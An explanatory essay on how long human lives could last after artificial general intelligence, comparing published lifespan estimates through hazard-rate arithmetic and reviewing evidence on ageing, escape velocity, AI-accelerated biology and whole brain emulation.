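# How long life could last after artificial general intelligence

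## What is being estimated, and how far apart are the estimates?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Many people who expect AGI also expect it to speed up medical research, and some think that people alive today could live far longer than anyone has so far. Estimates of how much longer range from a couple of decades to billions of years, and work on how long institutions could last includes figures up to trillions of years.

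These numbers are speculative, but people use them. Someone deciding how soon humanity should build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) has to assume how long people would live if it goes well. So does someone deciding whether a long drive is worth the small chance of a fatal crash. The assumed lifespan can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

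Some of the spread between estimates reflects real disagreement about biology and catastrophes, but a surprising amount arises because the estimates measure different things. The very largest figures do not describe people. Among the rest, some count years from birth, and others count years still to come. Some describe a typical life, while others average over many possible futures, most of which contain no long life.

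### Three durations

Estimates of how long life could last may refer to the life of one person, the life of a civilisation in which people can flourish, or the period during which physics permits life of any kind, and these are easy to confuse. A civilisation cannot continue once it has used up all the energy it can reach, and a person cannot outlive the civilisation for long. Someone might survive its collapse by a few decades, but not by a million years, because a body that medicine keeps young needs the medicine, and a mind on a computer needs something to maintain the computer. An estimate for one person's life therefore implies estimates for the other two, even if they are unstated.

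A civilisation can last a long time without its members living long. Civilisations have lasted for many centuries while their members lived for decades, and a very durable future society might also have short-lived members, or no people at all. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Artificial minds could run such an institution without any biological humans, and its goals could be good or terrible. The estimate of trillions of years is for how long an institution might last, so it gives a rough upper limit on human lifespans but doesn't indicate how far below that limit they would fall.

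Finnveden and his co-authors note that the Sun's expansion will end life on Earth in a few billion years. They add that a technically capable society could survive this by moving into space, but that even there it would eventually run out of usable resources, which sets the upper limit on how long it could last.

Authors also differ on whether to count years of life in a bad world. Zerner (2021), in *How much should we value life?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nobody would want to stay alive in a dystopia and so counts no extra years for that outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first counts the years and then multiplies them by a separate weight for their quality.

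### Terms

The definition of AGI at the head of this section follows Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who add that their argument does not need superintelligence. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely because, he says, nothing in his models depends on where the line is drawn. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the word AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies. The differences between these definitions matter less for lifespans than one might expect, but they do determine the date from which predictions are counted. Amodei's predictions, for example, cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

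A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Engineers might design one from scratch or scan a particular brain and simulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The second approach is called *whole brain emulation*, or often "uploading". None of the smaller figures below depends on uploading. Amodei thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle but probably out of reach within his five-to-ten-year timeframe.

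*Subjective time* is time as a mind experiences it. For a person with a biological brain, it roughly matches calendar time, but a digital mind could run faster or slower. Amodei supposes that powerful AI would absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, a digital mind could experience a million years in a civilisation that lasted only ten thousand. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that technological progress and social processes cause most wars and shifts of power, and that faster thinking would speed up both causes. If dangers per calendar year rise in proportion to the speed of thought, a faster mind can't expect to live through more subjective years than a slower one.

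*Lock-in* is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is largely settled. Finnveden and his co-authors define it by uncertainty. Before the event, a well-informed observer could not have said how the feature would turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real chance. They contrast this with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which depends on whether anyone could still change the feature. Human extinction is also a lock-in event under the uncertainty definition, so lock-in does not imply that anyone survives.

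### Hazard rates

The most useful tool for comparing the estimates is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that a person dies, or a civilisation ends, given survival so far.

If the hazard is a constant m, the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−mt). Adding up that chance over all future years gives the average remaining life, or life expectancy, which is 1/m. The median is the time by which half of all people have died. Setting e^(−mt) equal to one half and solving for t gives a median of (ln 2)/m, or about 0.69/m. The median is well below the average because a minority of very long lives pulls the average up.

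At a constant hazard of 0.07% a year, the mean survival time is about 1,430 years and the median about 990. One person in ten dies within the first 150 years, one in ten is still alive after nearly 3,300, and only 37% live to the mean. Because the hazard doesn't rise with age, a person who has already lived 2,000 years can expect another 1,430, the same as a newcomer. Today, the hazard climbs steeply with age and deaths cluster late in life, so the mean and median are within a few years of each other, and people are used to treating life expectancy as a forecast of when they will die. Under a constant hazard, lifespans vary too widely for life expectancy to be a good forecast.

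If two risks are independent, meaning neither makes the other more or less likely, the chance of surviving both for t years is e^(−at) times e^(−bt). The hazards therefore add to a + b, and the mean survival time is 1/(a + b). The larger hazard mostly determines the mean when it is much larger than the other. Suppose medicine, backups and careful engineering reduce someone's personal hazard to 10^−10 a year, which on its own would give an average life of ten billion years, but their civilisation has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ending each year. The total hazard is then barely more than 10^−4 a year, and the average life is about 10,000 years. Eliminating the personal hazard would add less than four days to that average, while halving the civilisational hazard would add nearly 10,000 years.

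So an estimate of a billion years for one person implies that the combined risk of death from all causes, including war, the failure of institutions and anything nobody has thought of yet, averages less than one in a billion per year. Over a century, that is a risk of at most about one in ten million.

The formula 1/m gives the mean lifespan only if the hazard m is constant. If the hazard instead starts at 1% a year and halves every century, the total hazard over all future time is about 1.44, and the chance of never dying is e^(−1.44), or 24%. The mean lifespan is then infinite, although most people still die and the starting hazard is higher than a healthy young adult's today. So someone can expect an extremely long life on the grounds that safety will keep improving, without claiming that the world is very safe now. The improvement does have to continue forever, or at least until physical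 limits intervene.

### The published figures

The table sets out the main estimates in order of size, with Bostrom's baseline for life without superintelligence at the top.

| Figure | What it measures | What it assumes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | Average remaining life, world population | No superintelligence | Bostrom |
| 60 years | Average remaining life | Superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing continues | Bostrom, low case |
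| About 150 years | Human lifespan, counted from birth | AI compresses 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, and the twentieth-century trend goes on | Amodei |
| 1,400 years | Average remaining life | Mortality stays for good at the level of healthy 20-year-olds | Bostrom, main case |
| 10,000 years | Average over good and bad futures | A 10% chance of living 100,000 years | Zerner, short version |
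| 24,000 to 54,000 years | Average over good and bad futures | A 24% or 54% chance of living 100,000 years | Zerner, worked versions |
| Billions of years | One person's life in the best outcome | People live as long as they like, and nothing stops them | Informal online writing |
| Millions to trillions of years | Survival of an institution | AGI exists and most of the world's powers back the institution | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman |

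Bostrom gets his baseline of 40 years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. His other two figures count remaining years in the same way, so the three are directly comparable. The difference between 60 and 1,400 depends almost entirely on whether medicine can stop the risk of death from rising with age. He calls the 1,400 conservative because a superintelligence could also cut deaths from accidents, infections and depression, and because the figure leaves out uploading with backup copies. In a preface to the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises against fixating on the specific numbers.

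Calling Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years "conservative" is fair for personal risks but more doubtful for other risks. He places the danger from AI at launch, when either everyone dies or the low mortality begins. The estimate has no separate allowance for a civilisation that survives the launch and fails later. If that civilisation ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of failing each year, the total hazard would be 0.17% a year and the average life would drop to about 590 years.

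Amodei arrives at 150 differently. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, and he projects another doubling because he expects powerful AI to deliver a century of biological progress within a decade. The business news site PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* that he repeated the argument as a conditional at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, saying that if science without AI would need a hundred years to double the average human life, AI might do it in five to ten.

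This is thin evidence for the particular number 150. The earlier doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Another would have to come from slowing ageing, which is a different problem, as Amodei acknowledges. He defends the extrapolation by arguing that smooth trends in complicated things are always made up of unlike parts. He also concedes that researchers might double the lifespan within the decade without being able to tell, since nobody would yet have lived long enough to show it. He suggests that lifespans could go beyond 150, because people who live that long may reach "escape velocity", meaning that medicine adds years to their lives faster than they live them, though he does not guarantee that biology allows it.

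His figure also counts from birth, so for a 30-year-old it means about 120 more years. That is the number to compare with Bostrom's 60 and 1,400.

Zerner assumes a life of 100,000 years after superintelligence, which corresponds to a hazard of one in 100,000 a year, about seventy times lower than the one behind Bostrom's main case. He does not derive this figure from mortality data. He considers lifespans from a hundred years to a trillion, says he is struggling with the question, and settles on 100,000 as a cautious choice. He takes more care with the probabilities. He first assumes a 90% chance that a 30-year-old lives to see superintelligence and a 60% chance that it turns out well, which gives an expectation of 54,000 years. The 60% comes from a survey of AI experts conducted in 2013, in which the average respondent put 52% on a good or extremely good outcome of AGI and 31% on a bad or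 extremely bad one. He then lowers the two chances to 60% and 40% to allow for nuclear war and similar disasters before superintelligence, and for the possibility that experts underrate the difficulty of making AI safe. This reduces the expectation to 24,000 years. A deliberately gloomy version, with 10% for each chance and 10,000 years of life, gives 100 years.

A commenter on Zerner's post objected that refining the probabilities was moot when the assumed length of life could by itself vary by ten orders of magnitude. Zerner had shown the problem himself when he remarked in passing that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of living ten billion years has an expectation of ten million years. That is about four hundred times his revised estimate, so adding this one possibility to the calculation would make the rest of it irrelevant.

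Estimates of billions of years usually don't include a hazard rate. They rest on the idea that superintelligence would solve ageing and then everything else, leaving only the limits of physics. This leaves out how long civilisation would last, and a person who lives for billions of years needs it to last that long too.

For their larger figures, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such institutions are feasible, and leave open how likely anyone is to build one. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long by stagnating completely. For a trillion years, they have to allow for the unpredictable behaviour of a universe only about 13 billion years old, and for alien civilisations, which they consider the most likely thing to prevent it. Setting aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible,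 and they would put at least a 20% chance on its being feasible overall.

### Why an average can mislead

Zerner's short version is the clearest example of how the expected lifespan can differ from the median. A 10% chance of living 100,000 years correctly gives an expectation of 10,000 years. But nine people in ten live an ordinary lifespan, which is therefore the median, and the tenth lives 100,000 years.

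His two worked versions differ much more in their medians than in their means. Lowering the chance of the long life from 54% to 24% cuts the mean by a little more than half. But if everyone who gets the long life lives exactly 100,000 years, the median falls from 100,000 years to an ordinary lifespan. The two versions therefore give opposite answers about whether a person will probably get the long life, though the change makes relatively little difference to a calculation that multiplies years by dollars.

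The same gap appears whenever an estimator is unsure how dangerous the future is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the hazard is 1% a year and a 40% chance that it is one in a million a year. Humanity survives an average of 100 years in the dangerous world and a million years in the safe one. The overall mean is 60% of 100 plus 40% of a million, or just over 400,000 years, while the median is about 180. It is a natural mistake to average the two hazards first and then take the reciprocal, which gives 167 years. The mean survival time depends almost entirely on the safest world the estimator considers and the probability assigned to it.

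The mean is still the right number for anyone who values every year of life equally, however distant, and wants to maximise the total. The median is better for judging what to expect, or how surprised to be by an early death. Reporting the chance of a long life and its length separately preserves information that is lost when the two are multiplied together.

If there is any chance, however slight, of a life that never ends, mean lifespan is infinite. Zerner notices this and says that even he is not ready to take the idea seriously. Bostrom keeps it out of his models by restricting them to what he calls mundane considerations and setting aside "arcane" ones, which include theology, infinite ethics and the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation. Otherwise, he remarks in a footnote, the expected remaining lifespan may be infinite "both with and without AGI". An afterlife, for instance,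 would not depend on whether anyone builds a superintelligence. If both expectations are infinite, we cannot use life expectancy to choose between them, so every finite figure in the table depends on leaving such possibilities out.

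## How long could people live if medicine stopped ageing?

Bostrom's two figures for life after superintelligence, 60 years and 1,400 years, differ mainly because the shorter one assumes that the risk of death keeps rising with age. It helps in judging either figure to know how steeply the risk rises now and how far a treatment would have to reduce that rise.

### The Gompertz law

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz told the Royal Society that the death rate rises exponentially with age over much of adult life. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) recounts how his work helped to found the statistics behind life insurance and annuities. Biologists later used it to describe ageing. The death rate at age x is m(x) = αe^(βx), where α sets the level and β the steepness. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this curve to American men in 2010–2019 and gets α ≈ 0.000058 and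 β ≈ 0.085. At that steepness the death rate doubles every (ln 2)/β years, or a little over eight. On this curve a man of 40 has a death rate of about 0.17% a year, a man of 70 about 2.2%, and a man of 90 about 12%.

Gompertz's law fails at both ends of life. Mortality is lowest at around age 10, according to *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics*, and accidents and other external causes produce a bump between 10 and 35. After about 80, death rates seem to rise more slowly than the law predicts and may even level off, although *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes some of this to bad data. Even a real plateau would not help much. On the fitted curve, a man of 100 faces a death rate of about 28% a year, and if the rate stayed there, he would live another three and a half years on average.

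Because death rates rise so steeply with age, halving them at every age would add only about eight years to the average life. Each person would face the risk that someone eight years younger faces today. A 90% cut would add about 27 years. If the steepness stayed the same, Bostrom's low case, in which superintelligence adds 20 years, would require cutting death rates at every age by about 82%. Amodei's lifespan of 150, twice his starting point of 75, would require death rates nearly 600 times lower than today's.

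This is also why curing one disease adds so little to a person's lifespan. The incidence of cancer and stroke doubles with age at nearly the same pace as the overall death rate, as *Hacking Aging* points out, so a patient who avoids one such disease soon develops another. The article infers that a single process, ageing, drives them all.

### Slowing, halting and reversing

A treatment that slows ageing makes the death rate rise less steeply with age. If it halved the speed of ageing in a man of 40, his death rate would double every 16 years, and he could expect to live about 65 more years instead of 40. At a tenth of the normal speed, he could expect about 175 more. Reaching Amodei's 150 years would require ageing to slow to somewhat less than a quarter of its present speed from the age of 40.

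If ageing stopped, a person's death rate would stay constant from then on, and their average remaining life would be one divided by that rate. The gain depends heavily on when their ageing stops, as these values for the fitted curve show.

| Age when ageing stops | Death rate per year | Average years left if ageing continues | Average years left if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.17% | 40 | 575 |
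| 50 | 0.41% | 31 | 245 |
| 60 | 0.95% | 23 | 105 |
| 70 | 2.2% | 15 | 45 |
| 80 | 5.2% | 10 | 19 |

In a blog post on the economics of AGI, Coey (2026) uses the US Social Security Administration's life tables to calculate that 70-year-olds would live about 50 more years, instead of 15, if their death rate stayed at its age-70 level. This is a large gain, but far short of a thousand years.

Reversing ageing lowers a person's death rate to that of someone younger. Unless ageing has also stopped, the rate then rises again, so how long the person lives depends on how often the treatment can be repeated. If it takes a man from the death rate of a 70-year-old to that of a 40-year-old, and he has it every 30 years, he can expect to live about 130 years after the first treatment. If he has it every decade, so that his biological age never again passes 50, he can expect about 365 years.

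The figure of 1,400 years assumes both complete reversal and a complete halt. Everyone returns to the condition of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there. Bostrom puts the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05 to 0.08% a year. He takes 0.07%, holds it constant, and gets 1/0.0007, which is about 1,430 and which he rounds down. The ends of his range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years, so the figure is not very sensitive to which rich country or which year one picks. (He goes on to use it in a model of when to launch superintelligence, which a later section takes up.)

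Bostrom notes that most deaths at ages 20 to 25 have external causes. The 1,400-year average therefore largely reflects how often young adults in rich countries die by accident, violence and suicide, and further progress against disease would not raise it much. If external causes account for, say, 70% of these deaths, curing every disease would raise the average only to about 2,000 years.

To have an even chance of living a million years, a person would need a yearly risk of death from all causes of (ln 2)/1,000,000, or about 0.00007%. That is roughly a thousand times lower than a healthy 20-year-old's. If eight billion people stayed at the 20-year-old's risk, the last of them would probably be dead after about 33,000 years. For a million-year life, accidents, violence and suicide would all have to nearly vanish. Repairing cells and tissues would not achieve that, so people would also need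 far safer surroundings, or perhaps backup copies of a digital mind.

### Escape velocity

A partial treatment for ageing could keep people alive until a better one arrives, and that one until the next, so they could benefit before a complete cure exists. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey gave this idea its best-known form, and de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, defines the threshold exactly. At the ages when most people die, a person's death rate rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine lowers the death rate at every age by more than 10% a year, the person's own risk falls as he ages, and his remaining life expectancy grows. De Grey calls this rate of improvement "actuarial escape velocity". He compares ageing to jumping off a cliff with an upward jet, which only delays the fall unless it is strong enough to overcome gravity.

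He argues that it is closer than it looks. A first generation of therapies that added 30% to healthy lifespan would give people about 20 more years, which he calls an eternity in science, and researchers could develop a second generation in that time. People who got the first therapies only just in time would live perhaps 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while those slightly younger might never become frail. He concludes that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

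The weak point is the assumption that each new therapy will arrive before the next cause of death does. De Grey divides the damage of ageing into seven categories and proposes a type of repair for each. If, for illustration, the seven contribute equally to the death rate and the first therapies repair six of them perfectly, the death rate drops to a seventh. But the remaining damage still doubles the risk every eight years, so the death rate returns to its old level after about 23 years. That is close to de Grey's figure of 20 years, and whether it is long enough depends on how hard the seventh problem is. It may be hard because doctors will never have seen a patient in whom only one kind of damage has gone on accumulating for 130 years, a difficulty he does not discuss at length. His answer is that research would by then be intense and would anticipate new problems further and further ahead.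 That is plausible, but it is a forecast about the pace of research and does not follow from the arithmetic.

The requirement that death rates fall "indefinitely" is also very demanding. After a century of 10% yearly falls, death rates at every age would be about 1/38,000 of their starting level. Repairing the body could not achieve that, because car crashes and murders would have to become rarer at the same pace. If medicine stopped ageing, death rates would realistically fall to about those of young adults and then level off, giving people an even chance of living another thousand years.

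Death rates are falling far too slowly to reach escape velocity. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, analysed deaths from 1992 to 2019 in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. They measured how fast the probability of dying fell at ages 35 to 54, 55 to 74 and 75 to 84. The average fall was between 0.7% and 2.4% a year, depending on sex, age group and decade. Escape velocity would need progress four to fourteen times as fast. At ages 55 to 74, progress has slowed, and for women the yearly fall shrank from 2.1% in the 1990s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

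### The evidence from people

S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues made the most prominent case against radical life extension in *Nature Aging* in October 2024. They examined data from 1990 onwards for the eight countries with the highest life expectancy in 2019, according to Bonnet and colleagues. Gains in life expectancy had slowed considerably over the three decades. Olshansky's team considered it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, and concluded that radical life extension was implausible this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing.

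That last condition matters more than the headline, because the data can't show what would happen if a treatment for ageing existed. They show how far one can get by preventing early deaths and treating diseases one at a time. William Mair, who studies the molecular biology of ageing, agreed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that medicine had done nothing between 1990 and 2019 to slow human ageing, and said nobody had put into practice any strategy meant to do so. He worried that people would read the paper as a reason not to fund attempts to slow ageing. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that Olshansky himself wants more research on ageing, with healthy years as the aim.

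A second study, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), reaches much the same result by a different method. The life expectancy that governments usually publish combines the death rates of people of all ages in a single year. It can stall for reasons that hardly affect how long people born in a given year will live, so the study followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Because many of those born between 1939 and 2000 are still alive, it used six forecasting methods to complete their records. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. All six methods forecast a slower rise after that, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. If the earlier trend had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The forecasts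 put average lifespan below 100 for every birth year up to 2000.

Forecasts of this kind have been too low before, so the team tested their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose outcomes are known. Some methods gave forecasts that were too low, but the error was smaller than the slowdown they now predict. The team also reran the forecast with death rates falling twice as fast. For Switzerland, the yearly gain in life expectancy rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well short of the 0.52 of the early twentieth century. More than half of the Swiss slowdown comes from death rates among children under five, which are now so low that reducing them further would add almost nothing to life expectancy.

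In the European regions where people live longest, such as northern Italy and parts of Spain, life expectancy kept rising at a nearly steady pace, by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Bonnet and colleagues also recall that many experts in the 1960s thought progress had ended, shortly before treatment for heart disease brought large new gains. But even a century of gains at these regions' pace would add only about 20 years for men and 12 for women.

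### The evidence from animals

Animals give more reason to think that ageing can change. No law of nature requires death rates to rise exponentially, as *Hacking Aging* observes, and in a few species they barely rise. *Natural killer cell-based senotherapy* names turtles and naked mole-rats as species with "negligible senescence", meaning that they show neither the usual increase in mortality with age nor the usual physical decline. The naked mole-rat is more relevant to humans because it is a mammal. It shows that a mammal's body can work this way, but it evolved to do so over a very long time and doesn't prove that anyone could convert a human body that already ages. A flat death rate is also not necessarily low, as the frozen 70-year-old shows.

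Researchers have lengthened the lives of animals that do age. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. It also lists removing worn-out "senescent" cells and epigenetic reprogramming, which resets cells towards a younger state. The effects are much smaller in mice. The Interventions Testing Program of the US National Institute on Aging, which tests each drug in parallel at three laboratories, has found several that reliably extend life. Coey writes that rapamycin is the most effective so far, with a gain of about 10%, but Miller and colleagues reported in 2014 that a higher dose raised median lifespan by roughly 23% in male mice and 26% in females. Amodei mentions drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

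None of these numbers transfers directly to people. De Grey himself argued in 2004 that a restricted diet, which lengthens life in many species, does so by a smaller percentage in longer-lived ones, so humans might gain little more time than mice do. Mice live only a few years, so if the same holds for rapamycin, which is uncertain, the human equivalent of the mouse result would be a gain of only months.

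De Grey also proposed a milestone for the field, which was to treble the remaining lifespan of mice from a long-lived strain after they had lived two-thirds of their normal span. A treatment begun in middle age would therefore make their total lifespan about 67% longer than normal. He thought this was highly likely within ten years, given about $100 million a year in focused funding, and he expected the news to cause pandemonium. More than twenty years later, the gains from rapamycin are still well short of that milestone. This is a reason to discount confident dates, though it does not refute his forecast, which was conditional on the funding.

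There are very few results in people. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argued that the apparent ceiling at around 122 years, the age of the oldest verified person, exists because nobody had yet applied anti-ageing treatments to humans. Since then interest has shifted towards reprogramming, where the difficulty is to rejuvenate a cell without making it lose its cell type or become cancerous. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer cell biologist, doubts that reprogramming or any other leading proposal will let people live as long as they like, because the parts of the body are so interdependent that blocking ageing would do harm elsewhere. Mair is more hopeful, but he too counts reprogramming among the moonshots that have worked in simple organisms and may or may not work in humans. A human trial that began in 2025 or 2026 could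 by now have produced evidence about safety and perhaps about the function of one organ, but it could not have shown that anyone will live longer.

### Could AI solve it?

Amodei expects AI to make biology progress much faster because he thinks the field is limited mainly by talent. In his view, a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of all progress. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or cheap genome sequencing. The same few researchers often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists could also often have made them years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, because biologists had known of the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them in parallel.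 He therefore expects progress to be at least ten times faster, with 50 to 100 years of progress made in 5 to 10. He does not expect it to be a hundred times faster, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

A common objection is that biology lacks the data AI would need. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people could quickly judge their answers. No comparable record exists of what happens inside human bodies over a lifetime, and it takes years to learn whether a treatment has helped. Amodei replies that this objection treats AI as a tool for analysing data. He has in mind a virtual biologist that would produce the missing data by designing experiments, directing laboratory robots and inventing new ways to measure things. He cites AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle,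 though he admits that it is a narrow one. Coey also finds AlphaFold encouraging, but warns that ageing may be messier than protein folding and harder to turn into a problem with known right answers to train on.

The reply is reasonable, but it only moves the bottleneck from data to experiments, and the slowest experiments on ageing are trials on people. Amodei argues that trials take long mainly because most drugs barely work, so detecting a benefit takes thousands of patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which were highly effective, in nine months. For ageing, where the outcome takes decades to appear, he thinks the most important need may be reliable biomarkers, measurements that show at once whether a person is ageing more slowly. This is somewhat circular, because the only sure way to check that a biomarker predicts a longer life under a new treatment is to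 wait and see who lives longer.

But the wait could be shorter than the objection suggests if the treatment works very well. Among untreated men who enter a trial at 70, the death rate rises from about 2.2% a year to 3.4% within five years. If a treatment stopped their ageing, the rate would stay at 2.2%. A trial with several thousand men in each group could detect that difference, so researchers could learn within about five years whether they had halted ageing in old people. They could not learn in that time whether the effect would last for a century, or what rare harms might appear after 30 years of treatment. Each round of improvement would also take another five years, so only one or two rounds would fit in Amodei's decade unless the biomarkers prove reliable.

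Amodei's argument from the historical trend is his weakest. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* describes how the twentieth-century gains he extrapolates came first from lower infant mortality, better nutrition and the control of infections such as tuberculosis and cholera. Only in recent decades have gains come from fewer deaths from heart disease and cancer. Rich countries now have few early deaths left to prevent. A better test is to assume that adult death rates keep falling for a hundred years at the rate seen in Western Europe, 0.7 to 2.4% a year. If death rates still rose with age as steeply as they do today (the Gompertz curve), this would add 8 to 29 years of life. Even if AI delivered all of that gain in a decade, people would still die at about 90 to 110.

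Amodei defends the trend by arguing that smooth trends always consist of unlike parts. In effect, he expects new sources of progress to replace the old ones as they run out. This has happened before, with heart disease, but it isn't enough to support a prediction of 150 while no treatment is known to slow ageing in humans. The better argument for long lives doesn't depend on the trend. Some animals hardly age, no known law prevents humans from doing the same, and the problem has never yet received a very large amount of skilled research. These facts make an eventual end to ageing reasonably likely if superintelligence goes well, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the first five or ten years will be enough.

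For young people, it may not matter much when treatments that fully restore youth arrive. At the death rates of American men, if they arrive in ten years, about 97% of today's 40-year-olds and about 70% of today's 70-year-olds will be alive to receive them. If they take thirty years, 79% of the 40-year-olds and less than 5% of the 70-year-olds will be.

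## Could digital minds with backup copies live far longer?

Even if medicine kept people's bodies young, accidents and violence would still limit the average life to one or two thousand years. Backup copies could remove most of this risk. If a person's mind ran on a computer and a fire destroyed it, they would lose only the time since the last backup, provided a recent copy was stored in another city.

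Living far longer as a digital mind would require putting a mind on a computer and keeping it there. Nobody has yet put even a worm's mind on a computer. Keeping a mind there is largely a matter of probability, and with backup copies the odds are very good unless something threatens all the copies at once.

### From brain to computer

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a plan for copying a human mind. Technicians first preserve the brain's fine structure with chemicals. They then cut the brain into very thin slices and photograph each one under a microscope strong enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Software lines up the images, follows every neuron from slice to slice, and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves. A computer then runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body or a robot so that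 it can perceive and move.

The process destroys the original brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living brain without harming it would be hard, though microscopic medical devices might one day manage it. A person would therefore undergo the process at death or die from it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers can image chemically fixed tissue as slowly as they like. So in principle, someone could have their brain fixed decades before anyone knew how to emulate it, provided the chemicals preserved what mattered.

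It isn't yet clear which details of the brain an emulation must capture. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is some level between atoms and behaviour below which finer events don't matter, much as a programmer can ignore the electrons in a chip. They call this "scale separation" and accept that emulation would be infeasible without it. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants thought the right level lay somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of a cell. Capturing that level of detail would require images with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

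Sandberg and Bostrom also define grades of success. At one grade, a model behaves like a typical human but doesn't resemble anyone in particular. At a higher grade, it keeps most of the memories and skills of the brain it came from, and only a model like that could extend someone's life. They set aside the grades that involve consciousness and personal identity. A later section covers whether a copy would be the same person.

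### How far the work has got

The table shows the state of the field and draws mostly on the review by Zanichelli and colleagues. A *connectome* is a map of the connections between neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest connectome | Best simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, from several individuals | Nervous system and body together, with realistic crawling |
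| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole central nervous system | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Detailed patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Runs near human scale with simplified neurons, as tests of the hardware |

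The Janelia Research Campus and Google released the most recent map, the fly's, in September 2026. It covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and is only the second complete connectome of an adult fly. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the work took about four years, with human proofreaders repeatedly checking the AI software's tracing of the neurons. A human brain has about 30 million times the volume, and in the human sample proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

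Researchers can now preserve and scan small brains well, and the remaining problem for those two steps is scale. Interpreting the scans is less advanced. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986 and still cannot reliably use it to predict what the worm's neurons will do. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside the synapses. Electron microscopes reveal little about those chemicals.

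Recordings from living animals could fill the gap, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammal's brain cell by cell in the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, then applying them to larger ones. Copying a person would depend entirely on those rules, because nobody will have a full recording of that person's brain to check the copy against.

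Claims about the last step, simulation, have gone beyond the evidence. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a whole fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model came from a paper published in 2024 and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. Eon hoped to emulate a mouse within two years. After the male fly map came out in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that "we have not uploaded flies". The hobbyist who made the Beat Saber video said that his fly had learned a single track and made little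 use of what it saw.

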